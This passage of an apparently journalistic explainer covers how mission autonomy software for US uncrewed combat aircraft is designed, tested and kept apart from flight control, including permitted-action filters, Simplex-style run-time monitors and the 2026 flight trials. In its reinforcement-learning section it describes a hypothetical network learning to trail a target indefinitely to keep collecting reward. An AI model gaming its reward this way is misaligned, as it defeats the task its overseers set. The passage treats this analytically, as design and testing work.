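| Fly straight at Track 7 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.865 | No: crosses the line by 6 km |
| Curve in from the north | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.790 | Yes |
| Stay on patrol and wait | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.530 | Yes |

The direct route would score highest, but it is not in the permitted set, so the software requests the northern curve.

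Designers could instead keep all three candidates and subtract a penalty for crossing the line. With a penalty of 0.05, the direct route would still score highest, by 0.815 to 0.790, and the aircraft would cross. A larger penalty would fix this case, but if the scores have no upper limit, a valuable enough target would outweigh it. Prohibitions therefore belong in the filter, with the score reserved for preferences such as saving fuel.

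The filter can also remove every candidate, for example when fuel is low and the only short way home crosses the line. Designers have to decide in advance what the aircraft does in that case. The software also cannot choose a route it never listed. If a descending approach would have been better than all three candidates, no one could tell that from the scores.

### When the picture is wrong

The filter tests each action against ŝ, the software's estimate of the world, so it can work perfectly and still permit a forbidden action if ŝ is wrong. Suppose an enemy has jammed satellite navigation for an hour and a half, and the aircraft's inertial unit has drifted by one nautical mile an hour. The aircraft is now nearly 3 kilometres further east than its software calculates. The filter permits the northern curve because it appears to pass 2 kilometres west of the line, but the aircraft crosses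 the line by almost a kilometre.

A safety margin helps if designers know how large the error is likely to be. If the position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, a route that should clear the line by 2 kilometres has about a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing it. With 3 kilometres of clearance, the chance falls to about 0.13 per cent. But a larger margin leaves fewer permitted actions. Under a 3-kilometre rule, the filter would remove the northern curve as well, and the aircraft would stay on patrol while Track 7 came closer.

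Adding a margin is less effective when an aircraft is misidentified or missing from the tactical picture. A rule against requesting a shot at a friendly aircraft relies on the label in that picture, so it can allow the request if the label is wrong. Similarly, a rule about keeping clear of other aircraft cannot exclude a route that would hit an aircraft missing from the picture.

*Ready, Fire, Aim*, by four US Air Force officers including Browne and Harp, argues that such errors are normal in air combat. Displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies or enemies as friendly, show tracks where nothing is flying, or miss aircraft that are there. An experienced pilot can notice that the picture makes no sense and look for more information. Software can do something similar only if its designers make it keep track of how uncertain each label is and let it choose actions that reduce the uncertainty.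 This also depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty, and Browne and colleagues point out that image classifiers often report high confidence when someone has deliberately fooled them.

### What a tester can inspect

Designers can build the choosing step in several ways, which differ most in how much a tester can learn without flying.

The simplest way to choose among permitted actions is to follow a script, a fixed list of instructions such as "if an unknown aircraft comes within 60 kilometres, turn towards it". A tester can read every line and predict what the aircraft will do. But a script has no suitable instruction for a situation its author did not foresee.

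A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, which the software checks from the top down many times a second. The top branch might avoid collisions, the next might keep the aircraft west of the line, and the one below might fly the intercept. Testers can see which branch was active at any moment and test each branch separately. Testing combinations of conditions is harder, because 20 yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways.

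With optimisation, designers write down the score and the limits, and a solver searches for the best action, as in the small worked example. A tester can read the score and check that each answer respects the limits, but usually cannot predict the answer by reading the code. When two routes have nearly equal scores, slight changes in the aircraft's picture of the situation can make it switch back and forth between them.

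Reinforcement learning replaces much of the hand-written logic with practice. The software flies many simulated missions, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts a neural network so that it chooses actions with a higher expected total, usually written as

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The tester can read the reward formula and observe what the trained network does, but the network's millions of numbers do not explain a particular turn. The reward may also encourage the wrong behaviour. If it pays for every second that Track 7 is within sensor range, the network may learn to follow Track 7 at a distance indefinitely, because completing the identification would end the payments.

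These methods can be combined by having a learned network score the actions and hand-written code filter out those that aren't permitted. Testers can then check the filter thoroughly, even though nobody can interpret the network's scores. This limits the harm a bad network can do, but the network can still choose a poor action from those permitted, such as staying on patrol while an attacker flies past.

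### The student pilot

Lieutenant Colonel Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit treats the software like a student pilot, giving it harder tasks once it has mastered the basics. Jensen told the panel organised by the Air & Space Forces Association that the eventual aim is a capability that equals a highly proficient fighter pilot's and can move from one aircraft to another. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told the same panel that trust comes from repetition and that crews should develop it before the aircraft enter service.

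This order is sensible because a failure at an early stage does little harm. But passing a test is weaker evidence about software than about a student pilot. An instructor who watches a student recover from one unexpected problem has reason to expect a reasonable attempt at the next, since people tend to fail in familiar ways. Software can handle a hundred intercepts well and then do something absurd when two tracks merge on the display. Every copy of that version has the same flaw, so many aircraft can make the same mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with a squadron's pilots.

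Pilot training also depends on the debrief, in which crews review a flight and ask why each person acted as they did. Jensen said they keep asking until they find whether the root cause was an error of perception, decision or execution. Engineers can classify software errors the same way if the software records enough. In the intercept, a log of the tactical picture, the candidates, the filter's results and the scores would show whether the aircraft crossed the line because its position estimate was wrong, because the filter failed or because flight control flew a different route from the one requested.

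Jensen's unit at first had software engineers search through code during debriefs, which he said would not work in a room full of pilots. He wants to ask a large language model what the software did at a given moment and why, and his unit has been working on debriefing tools with MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Colonel Helfrich's team is finding out which commands and parts of the logic it can extract. The team is doing this in a laboratory that Helfrich compared to the Joint Simulation Environment, the US military's detailed air combat simulator.

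A language model could help testers understand the log, but its answers can be fluent and still wrong. If a neural network chose the turn and recorded no reasons, the language model can only suggest plausible ones. Testers can check a suggestion by changing the supposed cause in the simulator. If the suggested cause is low fuel, they can rerun the mission with full tanks and see whether the aircraft still turns.

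### What the 2026 flights showed

Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, makes Sidekick, and Shield AI makes Hivemind. Both products flew on a CCA for the first time in February 2026.

Sidekick came first, on the YFQ-42A. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), the autonomy mode was activated from a ground station, and an operator on the ground then sent commands that the aircraft carried out "with high accuracy for more than four hours". The flight showed that the software, the interface and the aircraft could work together for the length of a real mission. General Atomics did not say how many commands were sent or define accuracy, so a failure rate cannot be calculated. It also did not give the type of commands, and simple heading changes would be much weaker evidence than the same number of intercepts.

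Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A about three weeks later, over the Mojave Desert. Shield AI's *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test* (2026) reports that the software completed every test point (a condition engineers planned to check) needed to demonstrate integration, including updates during the mission and "initial operational behaviours". The release does not list the behaviours, and its claim that Hivemind can respond to unexpected conditions describes the product in general, not a result of this flight. Anduril then switched to its own mission software in the air and flew the same tests.

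A Collins spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Sidekick had already flown on "three or four" platforms during classified development. Hivemind had already flown the MQ-20 Avenger, several Kratos drones and a helicopter. The Air Force paired each company with only one CCA type for flight tests, but requires each to fly both types in simulation.

Testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida use two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets roughly the size of a CCA, to test software that chooses tactics. Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot on the test team, described the trials at a conference covered by Aerospace America (2026). The team began with navigation and safety checks, then flew one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, using software that ranged from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning. Later, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s in a two-against-two scenario. The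 software had to request permission before each simulated shot, even when a neural network was choosing the tactics.

These trials showed that learned software can fly an intercept in a real aircraft under that rule. McMullen did not report how often each kind of software won, and the larger trial was mainly meant to study the pilots' workload. He said that creating the software had been easier than connecting it to old hardware and data links and making it meet requirements written without autonomy in mind.

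By September both CCA types had flown in formation with crewed fighters, but Newdick reported that Anduril was still working towards a true teaming demonstration. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, described the YFQ-42A's teaming trials as still to come.

The October flight in which an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A involved more than formation flying. But neither Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, nor ExecutiveGov specifies the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or the software product, so it is unclear from their accounts whether the software chose between competing tactics or flew a set pattern on command. The November formation flight under Hivemind added coordination between uncrewed aircraft.

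Emerald Flag, the CCAs' first large exercise, should be a harder test, but by early December the Air Force had not published any results. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026) that the service would "provide limited details" afterwards and would not discuss test plans or desired outcomes beforehand. If the Air Force publishes only successes, without the criteria it set in advance, the public will learn less from the exercise than its size suggests.

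After the 2026 missile firings, the public still does not know whether mission autonomy can find a real opponent and identify it correctly. DefenseScoop reports that both CCAs fired at digital targets, which exist only as data and do not reflect radar waves, so the shots could not test this.

### Simulation and surrogate aircraft

Simulation lets testers repeat a mission thousands of times with small changes, including situations too dangerous to fly. If one simulated intercept takes ten minutes, 200 computers can run 14,400 of them in twelve hours, far more than any flight programme could fly.

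Scenario coverage measures how much of the range of possible missions those runs have sampled. Suppose testers choose eight factors (such as the opponent's speed, the number of aircraft, the weather and the quality of the data link) and give each four settings, which makes 65,536 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings at least once, so testers can look for faults that depend on two settings without running every combination. A fault that needs three particular settings together appears in one combination in 64, and 200 runs chosen at random would have about a 4 per cent chance of missing it.

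These figures cover only the factors that somebody thought to list. Browne and colleagues' main objection to simulated data is the same: it contains only known variables, whereas an enemy in combat will look for situations outside them. They also object to tests that remove the problem of perception. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, software beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulation, but it received the opponent's exact position, speed and direction throughout. The contest therefore tested the search for a* with ŝ already correct.

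A large number of simulated runs can therefore give false confidence. A million missions without a failure would put the failure rate inside the simulator below about three in a million. But if the simulator leaves out something that matters in one real mission in 100, and the software fails in half of those missions, the real rate is at least 5,000 in a million. More simulated runs would not reduce that rate. Testers have to improve the simulator by checking its predictions against real flights.

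Some testing between simulators and CCAs uses surrogate aircraft, which carry the mission software and data links of the aircraft they stand in for but may fly quite differently. Helfrich said that an F-22 test with a surrogate had used the exact equipment the Air Force will field for commanding a CCA, and General Atomics regularly uses the MQ-20 as a surrogate. Results about messages, displays and the interpretation of orders should carry over well to the CCA, but results about tactics may not. For example, in a 90-second firing opportunity, a surrogate flying at 200 metres a second covers 18 kilometres, while a CCA at 250 metres a second covers 22.5, so a chase that the software should decline in one aircraft may be the right choice in the other.

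### What the rules ask for

US guidance on testing autonomy is spread over several documents. In December 2024 the Defense Department issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A companion manual covers how to validate the simulations testers use. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic developmental and operational tests that include a search for unexpected behaviour.

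The directive also requires developers to run regression tests on modified software after initial operational testing, repeating earlier tests to check that the change has not broken anything. They must automate these tests where feasible. Any new or revised operating state needs further testing, a rule that is easier to apply to a behaviour tree, whose states a tester can list, than to a neural network that moves smoothly from one behaviour to another.

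The Air Force is trying to collect test data earlier. In July its independent test centre observed a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where the Experimental Operations Unit flew YFQ-44As alongside crewed aircraft and ran simulated scenarios. Much of the event concerned other things, such as refuelling, loading inert missiles and relaunching (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, who commands the test centre, said that data from exercises run by operators could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process" (MeriTalk, *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*).

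In an exercise, operators are likely to ask for things that engineers would not, so the software faces more natural variety. But an exercise has its own goals, and its planners may never create the rare combination of jamming, low fuel and a misidentified track that a tester most needs to see. So observed exercises can add to a planned set of scenarios but cannot replace it.

### A hundred faultless sorties

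The 3/n rule applies to mission autonomy as well as flight control. If the software completes 100 comparable sorties without a particular failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 per cent per sortie. If the rate were 3 per cent and failures were independent, a pilot commanding four CCAs would see at least one fail in this way on about one mission in nine.

If the sorties are not comparable, a single upper bound on the failure rate for the whole programme obscures how weak the evidence is for the hardest ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 faultless sorties were patrols, 30 were ordinary intercepts and 10 were intercepts under jamming. The upper bound is about 5 per cent for patrols and nearly 10 per cent for ordinary intercepts. Under jamming, which the Air Force expects in a war, it is 26 per cent because there were only ten sorties.

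Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. A loss of control is obvious, but a poor choice of route may look reasonable to everyone watching. If the operator expected the aircraft to take the northern curve and it stayed on patrol, that could be a fault, caution or a better decision than the operator's. Unless testers set the criteria before the flight, they can easily explain away an odd choice, and they will count too many sorties as faultless.

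### Overnight fixes

The Air Force intends to update the software more often than every 100 sorties. Jensen said in February that when his unit dislikes something the aircraft did on a flight, he wants it to send the problem to the supplier after the debrief and have corrected software the next morning, though he admitted this "might be a little ways off". Helfrich said the contracts pay suppliers to act on operators' feedback, and that the first version will be a minimum viable product, with only what it needs to be useful enough to field.

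If the software really changed every morning and the aircraft flew two sorties a day, each version would get at most two flights. Two faultless flights on their own are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent. Daily updates therefore make sense only if much of the evidence from earlier versions still applies to the new one.

How much of the earlier test evidence remains valid depends on which step the supplier changed. Suppose pilots complain that the aircraft wastes fuel, and the supplier raises the weight on fuel from 0.2 to 0.5 and cuts the weight on identification from 0.5 to 0.2. In the intercept, the northern curve then scores 0.73 and staying on patrol scores 0.74, so the aircraft no longer investigates Track 7, although the intercept code is unchanged. A regression test that repeats old intercepts in the simulator would catch this overnight. Evidence about the filter remains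 mostly valid because its code is the same, but the new weights may send the aircraft along the line more often and expose the filter to cases that testers rarely tried.

A change to the filter or to how the software builds its picture of the situation calls for more caution, because every later step depends on it. Retraining a neural network is even harder to test, because it can change all the network's weights at once and leave no part as it was. Earlier flights are then evidence only that the training method has produced good software before.

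Suppliers can replay sensor data from old flights through the new software, which is an easy way to check whether it builds the same picture of the aircraft's surroundings. The recording becomes less useful once the new software chooses a different turn, because the sensors never recorded the view from that path. Testers then rely on the simulator again.

Browne and colleagues doubt that any number of quick fixes will be enough. In summer 2025, before either CCA had flown, they argued that perception, scarce data and vulnerability to deception are nearly insurmountable barriers. They cited, among other examples, KataGo, a Go program considered better than any human, which lost more than 97 per cent of its games to opponents who exploited its blind spots. They wanted the Air Force to buy only enough early CCAs for experiments until the software had been shown to overcome these problems. The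 Air Force instead ordered both types into production in June 2026, with a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

Their case has weaknesses. They used driverless cars as a warning and wrote that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully. Its progress had been slow and expensive, but its driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, however, had years of data from the same streets, and other drivers were not trying to deceive its cars. The 2026 flights also went better than readers of their article might have expected. But those flights tested integration, and the Air Force and the companies have published almost nothing from them about how the software performs when its picture of the situation is wrong.

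The best argument for overnight fixes is that an enemy will change its methods too. At the February panel the moderator, Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, raised war reserve modes, which are radar and jamming techniques that a country keeps hidden until a war begins. No test programme can include them beforehand. If an air force were losing one CCA in five on every mission to such a technique, a commander could reasonably accept a fix tested by one night of simulation, because waiting for 100 sorties would be much more dangerous. In peacetime there is no such pressure, and a fault in an update could kill the crew of a neighbouring fighter. The Air Force could change the weights in the score overnight but hold any change to the filter until it has passed a full set of simulated and flown tests.

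## How mission software is kept apart from flight software

Changing the mission software keeps the aircraft as safe to fly as before only if no fault in the new version can disturb flight control. A faulty version might use up processor time or overwrite memory that flight control needs, or send a message that flight control misreads. It might also request a turn that would break the wings, or make a series of requests that are each reasonable but together fly the aircraft into a hill. No single barrier stops all of these failures, so designers combine several.

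### Separate computers and partitions

The simplest way to separate the two kinds of software is to run them on different computers. A diagram in U.S. Air Force slides (2024) shows flight- and safety-critical processing separate from the mission computer, along with 1553 data buses. A 1553 bus is shared wiring on which one controller determines when every other device transmits. If the mission computer freezes, it stops responding, and flight control can continue without it.

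Two computers weigh more than one and need more power and cooling. Designers can instead divide a single computer into partitions, each with its own memory and share of processor time. A small, trusted operating system enforces the division. ARINC 653, a civil aviation standard, defines how such an operating system should work.

Suppose the computer repeats a cycle every 20 milliseconds. Flight control gets the first 8 milliseconds, mission autonomy gets the next 10, and the last 2 are for passing messages. If a fault traps the mission software in an endless loop, a hardware timer interrupts it when its 10 milliseconds are up, and flight control starts its next calculation on time. This protection slows the mission software. A route search that needs 30 milliseconds of computing takes three cycles, or 60 milliseconds, even if flight control finishes early in each cycle.

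Memory works in a similar way. Each partition can write only to its own addresses, and the hardware blocks any attempt to write elsewhere.

Partitions also reduce the evidence that developers have to produce. Under DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, two programs that share a computer without a partition must both meet the level of the more critical one. A partition lets developers hold flight control to the 71 objectives of level A and the mission software to a lower level, if a mission software failure would do less harm.

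The protection is weaker on chips with several processor cores. Programs on different cores have separate processor time but share the connection to memory, so one that reads a lot of data can slow the others down. A flight control calculation that takes 6 milliseconds alone might take 9 when an image-recognition program runs beside it, overrunning its 8-millisecond slot. Engineers therefore have to measure the calculation's time under the worst load other programs can create. Separate computers avoid this problem, though they may still share a power supply or a cooling system.

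### What crosses the interface

Partitions need one interface between them, because mission autonomy has to send flight control commands about where to go. A-GRA defines that interface. The Air Force published A-GRA in July 2026 together with the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA), a companion standard for connecting sensors, computers and displays, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

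A-GRA includes software as well as documents. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed A-GRA's standard interfaces and reference code, and a development kit for companies that write mission autonomy, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. All suppliers must keep complying with the standard as their products change (U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*).

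The public overview, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, explains the interface's purpose but does not list its messages. The table gives illustrative examples of what has to cross the interface, inferred from the division of work in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025).

| Information | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Requested route, heading, speed and altitude | From mission autonomy to flight control |
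| Actual position, speed, fuel and present limits; whether flight control accepted a request | From flight control to mission autonomy |
| Control-surface deflections, gains, votes between flight computers | Stays within flight control |
| Candidate routes, scores, tactics | Stays within mission autonomy |

The items in the last two rows make the software replaceable. A supplier can write mission autonomy software without knowing how the aircraft's elevator works or showing its tactics to the aircraft's manufacturer.

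Autonomy architectures also draw on an older message standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface. According to Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*, it defines a common set of messages, rules for who replies to what, and compliance requirements. Programmes can adopt just the messages they need. The standard does not specify how an aircraft encodes and transmits messages, so the aircraft's own network has to guarantee that they arrive in time.

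The division of work between mission and flight software can vary, as take-off shows. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes mission autonomy as the pilot that makes the flight software take off. But according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), General Atomics has demonstrated automatic take-offs and landings with separate flight autonomy software. Both can be right if mission autonomy may order a take-off but is not needed for one. An aircraft would be much less safe if it could land only with its mission software working.

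Faults in flight are harder to assign to either flight software or mission software alone. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs, an autonomy company, is working on the part of A-GRA for detecting faults, recovering from failures and adapting the mission. If the engine loses a third of its thrust, flight control can calculate how far the aircraft can still fly, but mission autonomy has the information about which airfields are friendly and whether another aircraft can take over the patrol. A good decision needs both, so the interface has to carry information about the damage as well as the order to turn back.

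### Checks on each request

A message can have the right format and still contain a dangerous number. If a supplier's code calculates altitude in feet but the standard specifies metres, a correctly formatted request for 3,000 will be wrong by more than two kilometres. Flight control software therefore has to check what a request would make the aircraft do.

The flight software can first check that the request comes from the mission software now in charge and is recent enough to use. At 250 metres a second, a turn request that is half a second old is based on a position 125 metres behind the aircraft. The flight software then compares the requested manoeuvre with the flight envelope, including the lower load limit that applies when the aircraft is carrying missiles.

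When a request fails the last check, designers can make flight control reject it or fly the nearest safe version. Rejection is easier to analyse because the aircraft keeps following the previous request, but that request may take it somewhere it should not go. The nearest safe version usually suits the mission better, though the aircraft then follows a path that no one planned. In the intercept, for example, widening the turn to protect the wings takes the aircraft further east or west than planned, which could carry it over the boundary line.

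Checking each request separately also misses dangers that build up over several requests. Ten requests to descend by 300 metres may each be within the envelope, but the tenth may take the aircraft into a mountain. To prevent this, the system must also check where the aircraft is heading.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, a design for using software that nobody can fully verify. It combines a complex controller, a simple trusted one and a rule for switching between them. In an uncrewed combat aircraft, the mission software is the complex controller and normally directs the flight, while a run-time monitor applies the switching rule. The trusted controller may only be able to level the wings and climb, but engineers can test it thoroughly.

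Many times a second, the monitor predicts which states (combinations of position, speed and attitude) the aircraft could reach before the next check. If the trusted controller could keep the aircraft safe starting from every one of those states, the mission software stays in charge. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over at once, because by the next check it might be unable to recover the aircraft.

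The main advantage is that safety no longer depends on the complex controller being right. Engineers have to verify the trusted controller, the prediction and the switch, which are all much smaller than the mission software. A neural network that nobody can interpret could then fly the aircraft. A new version could make bad choices without flying the aircraft into the ground, though the mission would still fail if the monitor kept interrupting the network.

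Designers also need a rule for returning control to the mission software. If it regains control at the height where it lost it, it may immediately dive again, and control will switch back and forth between the two controllers. A common remedy is to require the aircraft to climb somewhat higher first.

American F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind since 2014. Their Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. If it is almost too late to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g. The complex controller here is a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

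### Working out when to pull up

A ground-avoidance monitor needs to calculate how much height a recovery will use. In a pull-up at constant speed, the aircraft follows roughly an arc of a circle, and the height it loses before it is level is about

h = v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where v is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive, n is the load factor and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The n − 1 is there because gravity uses up one g of the pull.

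An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 213 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up. It also descends at v sin γ, or 125 metres a second, while the monitor detects the danger and the controls respond, so a one-second delay adds 125 metres. The monitor must therefore act when the aircraft is about 338 metres above the floor, the lowest height it may reach.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in a one-second delay | Height above the floor at which the monitor must act |
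|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 54 m | 65 m | 119 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 125 m | 338 m |
| 60° | 796 m | 217 m | 1,013 m |

The formula assumes that gravity fully opposes the pull throughout. In a dive gravity opposes it only partly, so the formula slightly overestimates the height lost, which is a safe error. For constant speed and load factor, the exact height loss is (v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)], or 210 metres for the 30-degree dive.

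Two other assumptions are more dangerous. The formula assumes 5 g is available instantly, so the one-second delay must include the time the aircraft takes to reach it. It also assumes the wings are level. An inverted aircraft rolling at 90 degrees a second takes two seconds to get upright and loses at least another 250 metres in that time.

The load limit matters as much as the dive angle. If heavy weapons reduce it from 5 g to 3 g, the pull-up from a 30-degree dive takes 427 metres of height instead of 213, and the monitor has to act at 552 metres. If the monitor had a lighter weapons load stored in its memory than the aircraft was carrying, it would start the pull-up far too late.

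A similar calculation shows when an aircraft must turn to avoid crossing the boundary line in the intercept. An aircraft flying straight at the line at 250 metres a second, with a turning radius of 1,300 metres and a one-second delay, has to start turning at least 1,550 metres from the line.

### False alarms and shared sensors

A monitor that acts earlier makes a crash less likely but also produces more false alarms. Suppose mission autonomy plans a low approach whose lowest point is 50 metres above the height at which the monitor acts. If the error in the height estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 metres, about 2.3 per cent of such approaches will trigger an unnecessary pull-up. Over 100 approaches, the chance of at least one unnecessary pull-up is about 90 per cent.

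If a cautious designer then raises the monitor's threshold by 50 metres, half of the approaches will trigger it. Improving the sensor works far better than adding margin. If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the threshold stays at its original value, the chance of a false alarm falls to about one in 3.5 million.

A false alarm could cause a collision as well as spoil the mission. An aircraft that pulls 5 g from level flight climbs 100 metres in a little over two seconds, and could hit a crewed fighter flying above it. The designers of the F-16 system ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above avoiding the ground, partly because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. Mission software doesn't switch off a monitor that interrupts too often, so the monitor's designers have to look for false alarms in the flight data.

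Monitors can also issue conflicting commands, such as a climb from the ground monitor and a descent from a collision monitor, so designers must decide in advance which one takes priority.

A monitor gives little protection against an error it shares with the software it checks. Suppose the aircraft's height estimate is 100 metres too high and both the mission software and the monitor use it. The mission software plans too low, and the monitor acts when the aircraft is actually 238 metres above the floor instead of 338. The aircraft then sinks 100 metres below the floor, which leaves 50 metres of clearance if the floor is 150 metres above the ground.

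Position errors can be much larger. If an inertial unit has drifted by 3 kilometres, the monitor may check the terrain map for the wrong valley. A radar altimeter avoids this because it measures the distance to the ground directly, but it points down and gives little warning of a cliff ahead. Using both sources and acting on whichever indicates the greater danger is safer but causes more false alarms.

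The trusted controller must also be reliable. General Atomics attributed the YFQ-42A's crash in April to an autopilot error about weight and centre of gravity, and Trimble describes that autopilot as newly designed. If a monitor had taken control away from faulty mission software, it would have given control to the same autopilot.

### Two mission packages in one flight

On 24 February 2026 Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's mission software, Lattice, repeated the tests and landed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that Colonel Helfrich presented the flight as proof that A-GRA allows quick changes.

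The flight showed that the YFQ-44A does not depend on a particular mission package. Flight control kept the aircraft flying before, between and after the two packages ran, and both could direct it through the same tests. If either package had needed its own version of the flight software, the aircraft would have had to land to switch between them.

It is weaker evidence that changing suppliers is easy. According to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), engineers from both companies had worked "shoulder-to-shoulder" for several months to connect Hivemind to the flight control software, running many simulations and ground tests on real flight hardware. Lattice came from the aircraft's own manufacturer and was not a candidate for the first batch of CCAs.

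The switch was also planned. Anduril's account leaves out how long it took and what the aircraft was doing at the time. Replacing the software mid-intercept would be harder, because the new software would need the operator's order, the boundary line and the history of Track 7 before it could make a sensible choice, and the aircraft would travel 250 metres for every second spent waiting for that information.

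Claims about how fast integration can be vary widely, partly because they measure different things. According to Open Arsenal's overview, suppliers can move autonomy software between platforms in hours. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it takes weeks, and the work with Anduril took months. Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, quotes an Air Force colonel on a laboratory result in which replacing a human-machine interface (the display and controls a person uses) took under five hours instead of four months.

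Some evidence suggests the approach is not limited to Anduril. Open Arsenal reports that Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft flew a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres under Hivemind, then switched back to Northrop's own Prism software.

The US Navy has tested autonomy in stages on the BQM-177A, a jet normally used as a flying target. In August 2025 the Navy and Shield AI tested the control laws and basic autonomous behaviours. On 11 December two BQM-177As running Shield AI's Hivemind software defended patrol areas against two simulated opponents, on orders from a virtual F/A-18. Southern Maryland News Net reports that the December event marked "major progress" in implementing the Navy's A-GRA interfaces, which suggests the work was unfinished. Testing the control laws first was sensible because it made them a less likely cause of any strange manoeuvre in December.

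Most of these flights used Hivemind, so they show that one supplier's software can move between aircraft. They provide less evidence about whether a new supplier could connect its software using only the published standard.

### Learned software in crewed fighters

Saab separated the Gripen E's flight-critical software from its tactical software so that engineers could add tactical functions without reworking the flight controls. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, a Gripen E made three flights with Centaur, an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

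The trial showed that a fighter with this separation could accept a learned agent from another company. But a pilot was aboard to take over and could notice problems that no designer had listed. Three flights without a failure are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent per flight.

The American X-62A trials gave learned software more direct control of the aircraft. The X-62A, which is modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft, flew dogfights within visual range against a crewed F-16 in 2023 as part of a DARPA programme. The learned agent gave manoeuvring commands, such as how hard to pull and how fast to roll, instead of choosing a route and leaving the manoeuvre to other software.

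That blurred the boundary between the two kinds of software. In an ordinary intercept, "turn to heading 060" is a tactical decision, and flight control works out how to fly it. In a close dogfight, how to fly the manoeuvre is itself a tactical decision. DARPA said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which would have put them little more than a second from collision if that was their closing speed.

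DARPA counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The programme therefore changed its learned software quickly, but treated the changes as flight-critical. It also used a form of Simplex, in which the X-62A's safety system could disengage the experimental software and return the aircraft to its standard F-16 controls. Safety pilots were aboard.

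According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, software now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat at longer distances. Longer distances better suit a design that separates mission software from flight software. Two aircraft 60 kilometres apart and closing at 500 metres a second are two minutes from meeting, so an extra tenth of a second at the software interface hardly matters.

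### The case for building it as one

Some manufacturers reject the separation. Skydio, an American maker of small drones, designs perception, planning and control together so that it can optimise them together, a spokesperson said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*. The company argues that performance depends on the whole system, so a separate autonomy layer reduces it.

An interface reduces performance when it carries less information than the software could use. Suppose A-GRA gave mission autonomy a fixed limit of 5 g, but the aircraft could safely pull 6 g after launching its missiles. At 250 metres a second, its tightest turn would then have a radius of about 1,080 metres, but mission autonomy would still plan for 1,300. An integrated program would use the extra turning ability immediately. With separate software, the aircraft's manufacturer has to send the current limit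 and every mission autonomy supplier has to use it.

Integration can also make a fault easier to find. If the aircraft oscillates during a chase, the cause may be the combination of how often the mission software changes its commands and how quickly flight control responds, even though each works well alone. One team with access to all the code can examine both.

But the argument for an integrated design is stronger for small drones than for a CCA. A small drone that crashes after a bad update may cost a few thousand dollars, and its maker can test a fix the same afternoon. In a CCA, an integrated design would mean that any change to tactics could also change the software that keeps a multi-million-dollar aircraft away from crewed fighters. It would also tie the Air Force to one supplier for both mission and flight software. Accepting a slightly wider turn to avoid these problems seems reasonable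 for the long-range missions planned first. For a close dogfight, the X-62A's use of direct manoeuvring commands under a strict monitor may be the better compromise.

### Can mission software change without affecting airworthiness?

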